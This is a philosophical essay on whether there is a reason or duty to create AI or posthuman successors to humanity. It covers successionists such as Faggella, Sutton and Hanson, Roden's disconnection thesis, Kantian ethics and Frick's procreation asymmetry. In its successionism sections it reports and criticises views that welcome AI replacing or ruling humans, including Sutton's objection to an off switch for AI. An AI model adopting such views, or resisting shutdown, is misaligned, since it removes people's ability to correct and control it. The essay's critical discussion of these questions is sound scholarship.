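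Lavazza and Vilaça can still argue that the robots might bring back conscious life. But the robots would then be valuable mostly as a means, and that value would depend on their chance of success. If the chance were one in ten, that part of their value would be a tenth of what the new life was worth. In their reply to Erler, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest combining silicon with lab-grown models of the human brain, which might bring successors closer to consciousness. That seems more promising than arguing that consciousness matters less than we think, but it makes the question of what we would owe the successors more urgent.

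### Whether we would be using our heirs

Parents often want a child partly so that somebody will keep the farm or speak the family's language. This doesn't seem wrong if they also love the child for her own sake and would let her choose a different life. Someone who creates an artificial heir to give our own lives meaning, or to look after our libraries, could have the same mixture of motives, so the heir need not be a mere means to our ends.

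Danaher uses a version of this analogy to answer the worry that people would see artificial offspring as products and treat them as servants. Many people already plan their children, and some pay for fertility treatment or surrogacy or choose among embryos, yet these children have not become a lower class. He adds that a being's moral status should depend on what it is like now rather than how it came to exist. This is a good reply to the claim that anything we manufacture must be a mere product.

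The analogy is weaker when it comes to control, because an engineer might be able to guarantee a robot's values, while a farmer can only hope that his daughter will like farming. Danaher needs heirs who share many of our values, and Lavazza and Vilaça want to select their traits in some detail. They also suggest that we might give the robots a fixed lifespan, so that the robots would have to build new ones and we could test whether awareness of death helps to produce consciousness. If the robots were already conscious, we would be cutting their lives short to serve our plans, and we would think badly of a parent who did that to a child.

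Lavazza and Vilaça consider whether creating successors is desirable only for us or also for the successors. They answer that perpetuating value is good for any being we can conceive of, and that successors would be in much the same position as humans, who also didn't choose the world they live in. But something can be good without being good for everyone involved. Guarding an archive for ten thousand years, for example, might preserve something precious but give the guard a dreary life. So anyone who creates a conscious heir for humanity's sake must also give it a life that is good for the heir. This requirement limits how we may create successors, but it doesn't add to our reason for creating them.

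### How many heirs we need

If these arguments work, they support creating enough successors to carry on what we value, which may be very few. Suppose 10 of the 100 minds in the addition case could keep up our science and literature, with a 90% chance of lasting as long as we care about. If separate groups fail independently, a second group of 10 would raise the chance that at least one lasts by 9 percentage points, to 99%, and a third would raise it by 0.9 points, to 99.9%. The total theorist, by contrast, counts 800 points of welfare from every group, so she has as much reason to create the tenth as the first.

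Someone who wants heirs might also want more than the bare minimum, because a single group might let poetry lapse and more minds might do better work. But she wouldn't want to exchange the 100 minds for 100,000 tiny ones that couldn't understand a poem or continue an experiment. She may care a lot about how long the succession lasts, which could make the number of successors large over time, but she wouldn't want a large population for its own sake.

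Kaczmarek and Beard think we must get as much value as possible from past sacrifices. If existence is a benefit, more lives might mean more value, and we could owe it to our ancestors to fill the galaxy. Finneron-Burns disputes that existence is a benefit. Without that assumption, we could honour the sacrifices by making good use of what we inherited and passing it on, and a modest number of heirs would be enough.

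The reasons also weaken when humans are likely to continue anyway. In the addition case, living people already carry on most of our projects, so artificial heirs would add mainly security and perhaps better work. In the replacement case, having 100 minds rather than 10 humans counts for little. The minds would have to be better at continuing what we value, and anyone who thinks humanity itself must survive would prefer the humans even then. Lavazza and Vilaça see no ethical appeal in simply trying to bring posthumans into existence, especially if this risks human lives. Their proposal supports designing successors now and perhaps keeping some ready, but not letting them take our place while we can still survive.

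## Views that value a successor for its greater powers or its difference from us

Someone who wants an heir wants it to resemble us enough to carry on what we care about. Other writers value successors for surpassing us. They think a mind far more capable than ours would be a higher form of life, and that we should welcome it even if it had no interest in our projects and we died out. Posthumanist philosophers are interested in how unlike us successors could be, but one of them, David Roden, doubts we could tell beforehand whether such beings would be better or worse than us.

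### Successionism and the New York symposium

*Successionism* is the view that it would be good for artificial intelligence to succeed humanity, or that it is our task to bring this about. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree.

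The guests also disagreed with one another. Some were transhumanists, who hoped to preserve some version of humanity by extending lives, enhancing minds and eventually uploading them. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be all right if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would in some sense live on because engineers had trained AI on human writing.

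The symposium's guest list shows that some people who build AI take successionism seriously. Vox concludes that it is not a fringe view, but the guests were invited sympathisers, so their attendance can't show how common the view is. The idea is older than the symposium. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, which he describes as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

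Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label excludes too many people. Many in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. They would accept an upload as a successor, but not a mind built from scratch. The difference may not matter much to people who aren't transformed.

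Predicting that AI will take humanity's place, approving of this, and holding that we have an obligation to bring it about are different positions, though they are easy to confuse. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone at a large AI lab who predicts that a superintelligence will rule over us permanently but says this is not the outcome he prefers. The researcher at the symposium approves of AI taking our place, or at least doesn't mind it, but he doesn't claim that stopping would be wrong.

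Public remarks are often harder to classify. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) discusses a post in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. The post expresses approval, but it doesn't mention a duty to create such machines, and humans might survive alongside them. Many readers still took Musk to mean that machines should replace us.

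People can also approve of human extinction without wanting a successor. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes views on which extinction is bad only because of how it happens, views on which it is also a further loss, and pro-extinctionist views. A pessimist who thinks that life contains more suffering than happiness might welcome our extinction but would be appalled if a trillion new minds followed.

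### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella defines a *worthy successor* as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would be glad for it to decide the future of life in our place. He requires it to be conscious and to have *autopoiesis*, by which he means the ability to keep evolving and generating new powers and experiences. Biologists use the word more narrowly, for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts.

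So capability isn't enough for him. An unconscious system would fail on the first trait however capable it was, and a blissful mind that never changed would fail on the second. At the symposium, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, with kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, we should let it.

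Consciousness plays a similar role in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory with the cosmologist Martin Rees. According to the show notes, Rees believes that squandering the chance to seed a far more diverse future would be a greater tragedy than losing our species.

Faggella's definition of a worthy successor only sets a standard, and doesn't by itself establish a duty to build one. Someone could accept that standard, conclude that nobody should build a superhuman mind until a design meets it, and be content if no design ever does. Similarly, the principle of procreative beneficence applies to which child parents should have if they are going to have one.

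But Faggella also makes stronger claims. He has written that creating a worthy successor is the great, and ultimately the only, moral aim of artificial general intelligence, and he has spoken of choosing one as humanity's responsibility. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes him to mean that we have a moral duty to produce a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar but now disagrees. Shapiro's reading is natural, though an aim for artificial general intelligence might bind only the people who are going to build it anyway. Faggella has also called the present race to build it reckless, so even if he does believe we have a duty to create a successor, that duty doesn't require us to hurry.

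His comparison with the torch supports the condition better than the duty. If we have already built a conscious mind that would carry the flame further, it may be wrong to stand in its way. We would need another argument to show that we should build one, because choosing not to create a mind doesn't extinguish one.

Joe Carlsmith gave Faggella a different answer in The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*. He would like the successor to be a civilisation that grows wiser, with AI tools helping us think more clearly and see what is actually good. If we want wisdom from a successor, existing people and their children might become wiser without creating anyone to replace them.

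### Sutton on inevitability

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. He gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023, and in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel he offered four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

- No government or organisation can speak for all of humanity and settle how the world should be run.
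- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop when machines reach the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

All four are predictions, and the last is the least secure because the most intelligent people don't run most countries. Sutton could reply that the gap between a superintelligence and a human would be more like the gap between humans and gorillas, and humans control what happens to gorillas.

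Sutton sees the arrival of designed minds as a great transition in the history of the universe, and thinks we could choose to regard them as our offspring and be proud of them. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces part of an essay in which he compares AIs to children and asks whether any parent would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA.

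The comparison with children is about how to treat minds that already exist. A mother who would be horrified by an off switch for her daughter has no duty to have a second daughter. The comparison also doesn't support giving a new mind unlimited freedom, because parents restrain a child who is about to kill somebody. The remark about DNA removes the objection that our biology makes us irreplaceable, but it isn't a reason in favour of succession.

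Sutton says that we should prepare for succession instead of resisting it, but this is advice about how to respond to something he expects anyway. If succession were inevitable, it would be odd to say that we must bring it about, since it would eventually happen whatever we did. We could still have duties about when and how it happened, and these might include delaying it.

### Hanson on AIs as descendants

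The economist Robin Hanson is best known in this debate for *The Age of Em* (2016), which forecasts the society that emulated human brains would form if they became cheap. He presents the book as a prediction, not a proposal. He has since argued that we should think of AIs in general as our descendants. We build them, train them on what we have written and fit them into roles that humans created, so they inherit a great deal from us, though not our genes.

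Hanson also argues that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. Our biological descendants will probably have values that we would find strange or repellent, just as our values would have shocked our ancestors. Few people think this is a reason to have no descendants. So if we worry about AI because its values may be strange, we should worry just as much about our distant descendants.

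Hanson's argument is a serious challenge to anyone who objects to AI successors only because they would be different, but it is weaker against someone who objects to how the change would happen. When values change over twenty generations, people in each generation have a chance to argue with their children, whereas a company could release a new kind of mind in an afternoon. Hanson could answer that human cultures can also change quickly, but then we may have reason to slow both kinds of change.

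If he is right that AIs are as much our descendants as children are, it is reasonable for someone to be content with AI descendants, and that might justify creating them. But children are equally our descendants, so a person who wants humanity to have descendants can satisfy her wish by having children. She does not yet have a reason to prefer machines, let alone a duty to build them.

### From "more capable" to "ought to exist"

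None of these men relies only on the claim that AI would be more capable than us. But that claim, or the claim that AI is the next step in evolution, often appears to carry the argument. With its missing premises filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. AI successors would be more capable than humans, or would be the next step in evolution.
2. Whatever is more capable, or comes next in evolution, is better.
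3. We ought to bring about what is better.
4. So we ought to create AI successors.

The third premise faces the usual difficulty that a good reason needn't amount to an obligation. The second premise is the missing value premise, and several considerations might support it.

That a being would be the next step in evolution is a poor reason to create it, because its place in a sequence is no evidence of its value. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself. A bacterium that resists every antibiotic is therefore a later and fitter product of evolution than its ancestors, but nobody has a duty to breed it.

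Successionists could instead propose that we maximise some quantity that intelligent life increases. *Alignment and succession*, an essay on successionist ideology, argues against maximising any such definition of value, including entropy, negentropy, Kolmogorov complexity and formal measures of intelligence. Working out what each measure would favour shows why.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million bits of English prose have more, but the patterns in English still allow a good compression program to shorten them a lot. A million coin tosses almost always have the most, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, and fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Someone who wanted to maximise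 Kolmogorov complexity would therefore replace meaningful text with random noise.

Entropy is no better a measure of a successor's worth. An isolated gas reaches maximum entropy when it has spread out evenly at a single temperature and nothing more can happen in it. *Negentropy*, which measures how far a system is from maximum entropy, would favour something like a perfect crystal close to absolute zero, but neither the gas nor the crystal is a worthy successor.

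Intelligence is a more attractive reason to value a successor, but it is mostly valuable for what someone does with it. The same ability can help a chemist design a medicine or a nerve gas. Lavazza and Vilaça, who proposed robots as insurance against extinction, suggest that even a superintelligence that ended humanity might be a reasonably satisfactory successor. This seems far too generous if engineers built the system purely as a tool and it killed everyone while pursuing a badly specified goal, without ever experiencing anything.

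Consciousness is the best candidate for most purposes, because a conscious being can have a life that goes well for it. But then greater capability matters only if it leads to better lives. Suppose one possible successor is a thousand times as capable as a human and has a welfare of 20, and another is no more capable than we are and has a welfare of 80. Someone who cares about good lives should prefer the second. This is now the familiar argument from welfare, and the references to evolution add nothing to it.

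Faggella also thinks that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered, and that we should build minds able to discover it. No fish could have guessed that there would be music or friendship, and it would be surprising if human brains had already found everything worth having. But the evolution that led from fish to us also brought torture and the dread of death, so a mind that explores further may discover new evils too. And someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry can believe that all these undiscovered goods exist and still deny that we must create beings to have them.

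### What the critics say and how successionists reply

Vox's main criticism is that value is always value to someone, not something assigned from a cosmic vantage point, and humans are valuable to us. When a successionist says that a more valuable species could replace us, Vox asks to whom it would be more valuable.

A successionist can answer that it would be valuable to its own members. If they are conscious, their lives will matter to them as ours do to us, and it isn't clear why only our point of view should count. This reply is fair for successors who exist, but if value is always value to someone, we take nothing away from successors by never creating them. So Vox's premise counts more against a duty to create successors than against the claim that they would matter once they existed. Whether humans may favour their own kind is a separate question, which depends on how far partiality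 can justify doing so.

Vox grants that successionists are right to expect people to look very different in a thousand or a million years. The usual humanist response locates value only in humans as they now exist, which Vox finds inadequate as a guide to the future. Diets and tools have long changed our bodies. A critic of successionism therefore doesn't have to oppose every enhancement, but she does have to explain which changes would go too far.

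In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) says he thinks Agar's case against radical enhancement works well against completely alien machine minds. Hughes is a transhumanist whom Agar criticised in 2010, and he still defends gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings. But even if alien machine minds were benevolent, we would be living under a power we couldn't understand, and nothing obliges us to create beings that would replace or govern us. A successionist who values the machines' greater understanding might think it worth living under such a power. That would make creating them permissible at most, unless she could also show that we owe it to someone.

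One reader, replying to *Alignment and succession*, accepts its criticism of formulas and writes that we should be extremely sceptical of any mathematics that implies a uniform gas cloud or a giant random matrix has the most value. But the reader thinks a successionist needn't maximise anything. The reader says it would be crazy to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an older model from Anthropic, because such a system couldn't even sustain itself. In the future, though, people might think that their own AI was unusually compassionate, intelligent and poetic. The reader adds that every forest on Earth could be made better still.

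This version of successionism is much more plausible, since it starts from qualities we already admire, but it still doesn't show that we should be replaced. A woman whose friend is kinder and funnier than her brother has good reason to value the friend, but no reason to want the friend to take her brother's place. The forest is also a doubtful example. Planting rare trees in a wood may improve it, but clearing it to build a finer botanical garden does not. And an AI's compassionate manner would matter much less if the AI were not conscious and so could not feel compassion.

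Other critics ask why people believe in successionism. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, argues that people building a technology they think might be catastrophic feel discomfort, which grows as the technology gets closer and is strongest for those who work nearest to it. This discomfort draws them to stories in which they are heroes on the right side of history and the future will be good. Successionism is one such story, though Kulveit says it is less common than other justifications, such as that it is better if the good guys build the technology first.

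Kulveit's explanation might account for the view's spread, but it does not show that the view is false. A successionist could say much the same of her opponents, because the belief that humans are irreplaceable is comforting to humans. The explanation does give us a reason not to be impressed merely because many AI researchers find succession acceptable, but it does not weaken Faggella's argument about consciousness.

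### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden takes strange successors seriously without claiming that they would be better. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he defends *speculative posthumanism*, the claim that technological change could produce descendants of ours who are no longer human. He doesn't define these posthumans by a special trait such as great intelligence. He doubts that humans have an essence, so he also doubts that there is a fixed list of features a posthuman would have to lack.

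He suggests that humans belong to a large system, the *Wide Human*, which also contains our tools, cities, languages and domestic animals. On his definition, a descendant of this system becomes posthuman if technical change enables it to act and sustain itself outside the system, and it no longer depends on playing a part in it. He calls this event a *disconnection*, and the *disconnection thesis* is the claim that becoming posthuman consists in such an event. The descent can be technological rather than biological, so a machine could qualify.

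A sheepdog belongs to the human system because it works for a shepherd, but the wild offspring of runaway dogs don't. Similarly, an upload who works as an accountant and pays rent for her computer time would still be inside the system, even if her mind were very odd. A network of machines that mined its own metals, built its own parts and pursued its own ends would be outside it. Roden therefore uses "posthuman" more narrowly than most people do, since the accountant might already count as posthuman in the usual sense.

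The thesis has the awkward consequence for ethics that we can find out what a given kind of posthuman is like only after it exists. On Roden's account, the difference between humans and posthumans emerges over time, between particular individuals, and different disconnections could produce very different beings. There is therefore no posthuman essence from which we might deduce what posthuman lives would be like. He also rejects philosophical arguments that every possible agent must share certain features of our thought or experience, which would have put some limits on what posthumans could be like.

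Roden illustrates the problem with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which a system called Economics 2.0 computes supply and demand too fast for beings with a continuous personal consciousness to keep up. Software agents with no first-person experience exchange bids and requests, and the system breaks up inhabited planets for more productive use. Stross portrays this as dreadful and funny. But a novelist can stipulate what such a world is worth, and we couldn't do that if we met real posthumans.

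The example casts doubt on the claim that successors would be ends in themselves, which is the first step in the argument from their value to a duty to create them. If some posthumans had nothing like a human self, we might not know whether they had lives that could go well or badly. We might also be wrong to assume that only beings with selves like ours can matter.

Roden argues that we have an interest in knowing what posthumans would be like, since our own technology might lead to them. We can find out only by witnessing them, so he concludes that we have an interest in making them or becoming them. He calls this somewhat paradoxical. It falls well short of an obligation, because an interest in knowing something is only a pro tanto reason to find out, and other reasons can outweigh it. For example, we would learn something about nuclear war by having one, but the harm would be a much stronger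 reason not to.

The value of this knowledge depends on what we could do with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new kind of posthuman is equally likely to have a value of 100 or −100. If we couldn't undo a bad result, creating them would have an expected value of zero, and we would learn their value too late to act on it. If we could undo a bad result with a net loss of 10, the expected value would be 45 (half of 100 minus half of 10). Creating them to find out is therefore worthwhile only if we could undo a bad result.

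Posthumans in Roden's sense have escaped the human system, so they are the beings we would be least able to stop. Stopping them might also mean killing beings with moral status. Becoming posthuman ourselves seems safer, because we could proceed in small steps and stop if we disliked the results. But we may learn little about the last step from the early ones, and by the time we reach it we may have changed too much to judge it as we would now.

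The interest that Roden thinks we have in knowing what posthumans would be like also depends on our being likely to produce them. If humanity could reliably choose not to, the question might still be fascinating, but we would have no urgent need to answer it.

### Braidotti and Haraway on concern for nonhumans

Posthumanism is also the name of a movement in the humanities that has little to do with building successors. Its members criticise the idea that humans are separate from nature and superior to it, and describe people as part of a web of relations with animals, machines and the Earth. Rosi Braidotti and Donna Haraway have shaped the movement, although Haraway has said she isn't a posthumanist.

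In *The Posthuman* (2013), Braidotti proposes an ethics based on an enlarged sense of connection between oneself and others, including nonhuman others. She thinks self-centred individualism is the main obstacle to this. She defends an egalitarianism centred on *zoe*, a Greek word she uses for the life that humans and other beings share, partly in opposition to the way advanced capitalism treats living things of every species as commodities.

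Egalitarianism of this kind implies that we shouldn't treat a cow, a river or perhaps a machine as mere material, but not that we should increase the number of cows. It would be strange to use it to support manufacturing minds in bulk, since a company that bred artificial beings for profit would be a clear example of what Braidotti opposes. She welcomes some of the ways technology is changing us, but she can welcome a change in how we relate to others without wanting a superior species to replace us.

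Haraway is more direct about population size. Her slogan in *Staying with the Trouble* (2016) is "Make Kin Not Babies!" By kin she means more than relatives by birth, and she wants people to form lasting ties of care with one another and with other species. People can make kin with beings that already exist, such as an ageing neighbour or an endangered butterfly, so following the slogan requires new relationships but not new beings.

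The book ends with a story about five generations of a character called Camille. In Camille's communities, each new child has at least three parents, and some children receive genes from a threatened species that they will spend their lives protecting. The first Camille carries traits of the monarch butterfly. The human population rises from 8 billion to 10 billion, then falls to 3 billion over about three centuries. People in Haraway's future create altered descendants rarely and with great care, to look after creatures that already exist.

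This ethics might still give us a reason to create successors. If relationships between different kinds of being are good, a new kind of being would make more of them possible. But the same argument would support having another child, and Haraway thinks we should have far fewer children. Her view and Braidotti's both fit the idea that moral concern governs how we treat others, and neither requires that the world be better with more of them in it.

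### Judging a successor in advance

Faggella and Roden disagree about what we can know about successors in advance. To prefer that a successor decide the future, as Faggella's definition requires, we have to be able to judge it before we hand over control. Roden thinks we can't judge posthumans until they exist, and that we may struggle even then.

Faggella is in a difficult position because he agrees with part of Roden's case. If most value is undiscovered, a successor that pursued it might do things that looked pointless or monstrous to us, and we couldn't tell whether it had found a new good or gone wrong. If its conduct looked good to us, that would be because it served values we already have, such as happiness and knowledge. We would then have an ordinary argument about welfare or about heirs, in which the successor's resemblance to us would matter more than its superiority.

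He could reply that we don't need to foresee everything. Parents can't predict what their children will love, but they can hope to raise them well, and engineers might likewise check for consciousness and leave the rest open. This is reasonable, but nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and a very capable system might lack it, as *Accelerando* illustrates.

Even a fairly good test would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose one design in 20 would be a worthy successor, and a test passes 90% of the worthy designs and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 designs, 45 of the 50 worthy ones and 95 of the 950 unworthy ones would pass. A design that passed would then have about a 32% chance of being worthy. That might be good enough for an experiment we could stop, but not for a decision to let something else determine the future of life.

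## The view that ends are to be respected, not multiplied

Most arguments for creating successors pick out something valuable about them, such as their welfare, virtue or intelligence, and conclude that the world should contain more of it. Many philosophers think this misunderstands what it is to value someone as an end. On their view, the value of successors would give us strong reasons to treat them well once they existed, but no reason to create them.

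### Kant on ends that already exist

The idea goes back to Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). An end is usually something that doesn't exist yet and that we hope to produce, such as the table a carpenter is making. Kant thinks a rational being is an end in a different, negative sense, as something that exists independently of our plans and that we must never act against. Suppose I am tempted to get a loan by falsely promising to repay it. The lender is a person who can decide for himself what to do with his money, and this limits how I may pursue the results I want.

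Kant also distinguishes price from dignity. If something has only a price, we can replace it with an equivalent, but nothing is equivalent to a being with dignity. So we can't justify destroying one rational being by promising to make two more. It is also unclear that two beings with dignity are better than one the way two tables are better than one.

Kant asks for more than restraint. He says that humanity could survive if nobody ever helped anyone else, but that people would then not be fully treating one another as ends. He thinks we must also adopt other people's ends as our own, as far as we can. This is a positive duty, but it is a duty to promote the ends that people have, and a being that never exists has none.

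In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that parents bring a person into the world without his consent, and so owe it to him to make him content with his condition as far as they can. They may not destroy him as if he were a thing they had made. An engineer who built a rational mind would presumably have the same duties, because Kant meant his principles to hold for all rational beings. But these duties begin with the decision to create someone and don't require anyone to make that decision.

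### Whether Kantians should want rational life to continue

Kant sometimes writes as if it matters that rational beings exist. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he says that without human beings the whole of creation would be a mere desert, existing in vain. A Kantian could argue from this that only rational beings have unconditional worth, that a world without them would contain nothing of such worth, and that we must therefore make sure some come after us.

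The last step doesn't follow. Kant's remark is about whether nature has a final purpose, not about what we must do. An empty universe would lack anything of unconditional worth, but no one would have been disrespected. To derive a duty to create rational beings, we would have to treat them as results to produce, and Kant says we should not think of them that way.

A second argument uses Kant's test of whether we could will that everyone act on our principle. If everyone decided to have no children, rational life would end. But we can easily conceive of such a world. Rational life would end much sooner if nobody farmed, yet no particular person has a duty to farm. Someone might answer that a childless woman can't will universal childlessness, because she will need younger people to look after her when she is old. But this gives her a reason to want carers, and a robot with no moral status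 might do just as well.

Kant also held that we must promote the *highest good*, a world in which people are virtuous and as happy as their virtue deserves. Such a world needs inhabitants, so the highest good is probably the best Kantian basis for a duty to continue rational life. But the proportion between virtue and happiness doesn't improve when the population grows. At most, the argument requires that some rational beings exist, and our own children would be enough to meet that requirement.

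### Valuing something without wanting more of it

Several later philosophers have defended Kant's distinction without the rest of his system. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that if a man betrayed a friend in order to make several new ones, we wouldn't say this showed how much he valued friendship. He similarly holds that appreciating the value of human life is mainly a matter of seeing reasons not to destroy lives, to protect them and to want them to go well. Most of these reasons come from concern for the people whose lives they are.

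J. David Velleman argues in "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999) that love is a response to a person as she already is and need not aim at any result. He has also argued that a person's good is worth caring about only out of concern for the person. If he is right, we can't appeal to a possible mind's welfare to show that the mind ought to exist, since its welfare would matter only because the mind did.

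The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin draws this distinction in *Life's Dominion* (1993), a book about abortion and euthanasia. We want more of some things, such as knowledge, however much we already have. We honour other things once they exist, without wanting more of them. Dworkin did not wish Tintoretto had painted more pictures, but he would have been appalled if someone had destroyed one he did paint. He thinks human life is like this. It isn't important that there be more people, but once a life has begun, it is important that it flourish and not be wasted. He traces this importance partly to what nature and human beings have invested in each life. An artificial mind would lack the natural investment, but it might have a great deal of human investment.

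These examples show that it makes sense to honour something without wanting more of it, but not that we have no reason to create people. Someone who loves Tintoretto could reasonably wish he had painted ten more pictures. A total theorist can agree that we shouldn't betray one friend to gain two, yet still think it good to make new friends when we betray nobody. The view needs an argument that the good of a possible person gives us no reason to create her.

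### Frick's argument from why welfare matters

Frick makes such an argument in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). He developed an earlier version in his dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), for which Scanlon was one of his advisors.

Frick argues against the *teleological* view that the only proper response to something valuable is to promote it, by bringing about as much of it as possible. On this view, if we have reason to increase the welfare of existing people, we have the same kind of reason to create new people with welfare. Frick thinks this is plainly wrong for most other values. We have reason to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create people just so that they could treat one another justly. If justice required this, its demands would be limitless, since we could always add more people.

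He thinks that earlier opponents of the total view gave up too little, because they still accepted that welfare is something to promote and changed only whose welfare counts. *Presentism* counts only people who are alive now, so it doesn't treat a child's future misery as a reason not to conceive her. *Actualism* counts everyone who will ever live, given what we actually do. This captures the procreation asymmetry but has a strange result when we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Only the suffering of the one we create counts, so whichever we create, we should have created the other. Neither view can explain why a woman should have a very happy child rather than a different, moderately happy one, because the moderately happy child is no worse off than she could have been.

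Frick therefore changes the account of how welfare matters. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It matters that people have welfare only because the people themselves matter.
2. A person matters because she has moral status, which depends on properties such as having a good of her own and being able to choose ends.
3. She has these properties only in outcomes in which she exists.
4. So her lack of happiness is a moral concern only in outcomes in which she exists.
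5. So if we never create her, there is nothing to regret on her account, and the happiness she would have had was no reason to create her.

The first premise is close to Velleman's claim about a person's good. The conclusion is one half of the asymmetry. The other half is that a person's possible misery seems to be a reason not to create her. The argument doesn't yet explain this, since a miserable person who is never created doesn't exist either.

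### Promises and the wide-scope principle

Frick explains both halves by comparing creating people with making promises. If I promise to walk your dog tomorrow, I have a reason to walk it. If I know I will be away, I have a reason not to make the promise. But being able to keep the promise is no reason to make it. Practical needs can work the same way. A climber on Everest needs an oxygen mask, so not having one is a reason to stay at home, but owning one is no reason to go.

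We can state a conditional reason about creating people in two ways:

- **Narrow scope:** If I create a person, I have a reason to give her a life worth living.
- **Wide scope:** I have a reason to make it the case that, if I create a person, she has a life worth living.

On the narrow reading, I have no reason concerning the child's welfare until I create her, so her future misery can't count against creating her. The wide-scope reason, which Frick calls the *Threshold Requirement*, applies to me already. I can comply with it either by creating someone with a life worth living or by creating no one.

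He then adapts two rules of inference from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan. If I have created a person, or can no longer avoid creating one, I have a reason to give her a life worth living (Rule 1). If I can't give a person such a life, I have a reason not to create her (Rule 2). So an engineer who knows that a mind of a certain design would suffer incurably has a reason not to build it. If she has already built a mind that could do well, she has a reason to make sure it does. But nothing in the principle or the rules gives her a reason to build a mind because it would be happy.

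Rule 2 may be too narrow. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, points out that the rule covers cases where the bad outcome is unalterable, while the asymmetry should arguably also hold where it is merely foreseeable. Suppose a company could give its artificial minds good lives but will overwork them until they are miserable. Because the company could treat them well, Rule 2 doesn't apply. Frick can still say that the company has a reason not to both create the minds and mistreat them, but anyone who knew the company's plans would want to say simply that it shouldn't create them.

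### How the theory handles the non-identity problem

The Threshold Requirement doesn't determine which of two happy people we should create. Frick answers this question with *contrastive reasons*, which are reasons to do one thing rather than another. Someone with two working oxygen masks has a reason to take the better one if she climbs, even though neither mask gives her a reason to climb. Similarly, if I am going to create a particular person, I have a reason to make her life better rather than worse.

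The *Selection Requirement* extends this to different people. Suppose I can create either of two people, both of whom would have lives worth living. If I create anyone, I have reason to create the one who would live better. Frick explains this by saying that we have reason to want each person who exists to live as well as possible in absolute terms. By choosing the happier person, we get closer to the world we would then have reason to want. This gives the verdict most people reach about Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl without implying that she had any reason to become a mother.

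In the selection case, then, we have a reason to create the being at 80 rather than the being at 50. In the addition case, the 8,000 points of welfare that the 100 minds would enjoy give us no reason to create them. We might still have other reasons to create them, such as wanting someone to finish our work.

The replacement case is more complicated because the two groups differ in size. If we will create 10 successors whatever we choose, the theory favours 10 minds at 80 over 10 humans at 50. It gives us no reason to create the other 90 minds for their own sake, although most of the 7,500-point gap comes from them. If we could also create no one, the contrastive reason is not a reason to create even the first 10. It counts against choosing the humans when the minds are available, but living people's wish for human descendants, or the value Frick finds in humanity's survival, might outweigh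 it.

Frick mentions a qualification that could matter a lot for super-beneficiaries. Someone might accept the asymmetry only for lives up to a certain level of welfare and hold that we have reason to create anyone who would live better than that. He says his defence could be adapted to this version. If the limit were 70, the humans at 50 would fall below it and the minds at 80 above it, so we would have a reason to create all 100 minds. But it is hard to see how the argument about why people matter could support such a limit, because a person at 80 is no more an end in herself than a person at 50, and her happiness depends just as much on her existing.

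### Whether the theory explains the asymmetry or assumes it

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think Frick's theory is more plausible than its predecessors but doesn't explain the procreation asymmetry. They argue that it depends on a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect reaffirms the original one, and that the wide-scope principle doesn't help.

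The sentence "If I create a person, she has a life worth living" is false only if I create a person whose life is not worth living. A reason to make it true is therefore a reason to avoid creating such a person, which is half of the asymmetry. The other half requires that we have no separate reason to create happy people, and the principle doesn't rule out such a reason.

Aaron makes the problem vivid by describing a *negative conditional reason*. Consider the sentence "If I create a person, her life is not happy". The negative reason is a reason to make this sentence false, and the only way to do that is to create someone who is happy. The two reasons differ over creating no one:

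| What we do | Complies with Frick's reason? | Complies with the negative reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Create no one | Yes | No |
| Create a happy person | Yes | Yes |
| Create a miserable person | No | No |

Someone who accepts both reasons has a reason to create happy people and a reason not to create miserable ones, just as the total view implies. Both reasons are conditional, so we can't decide which to accept by looking at their form.

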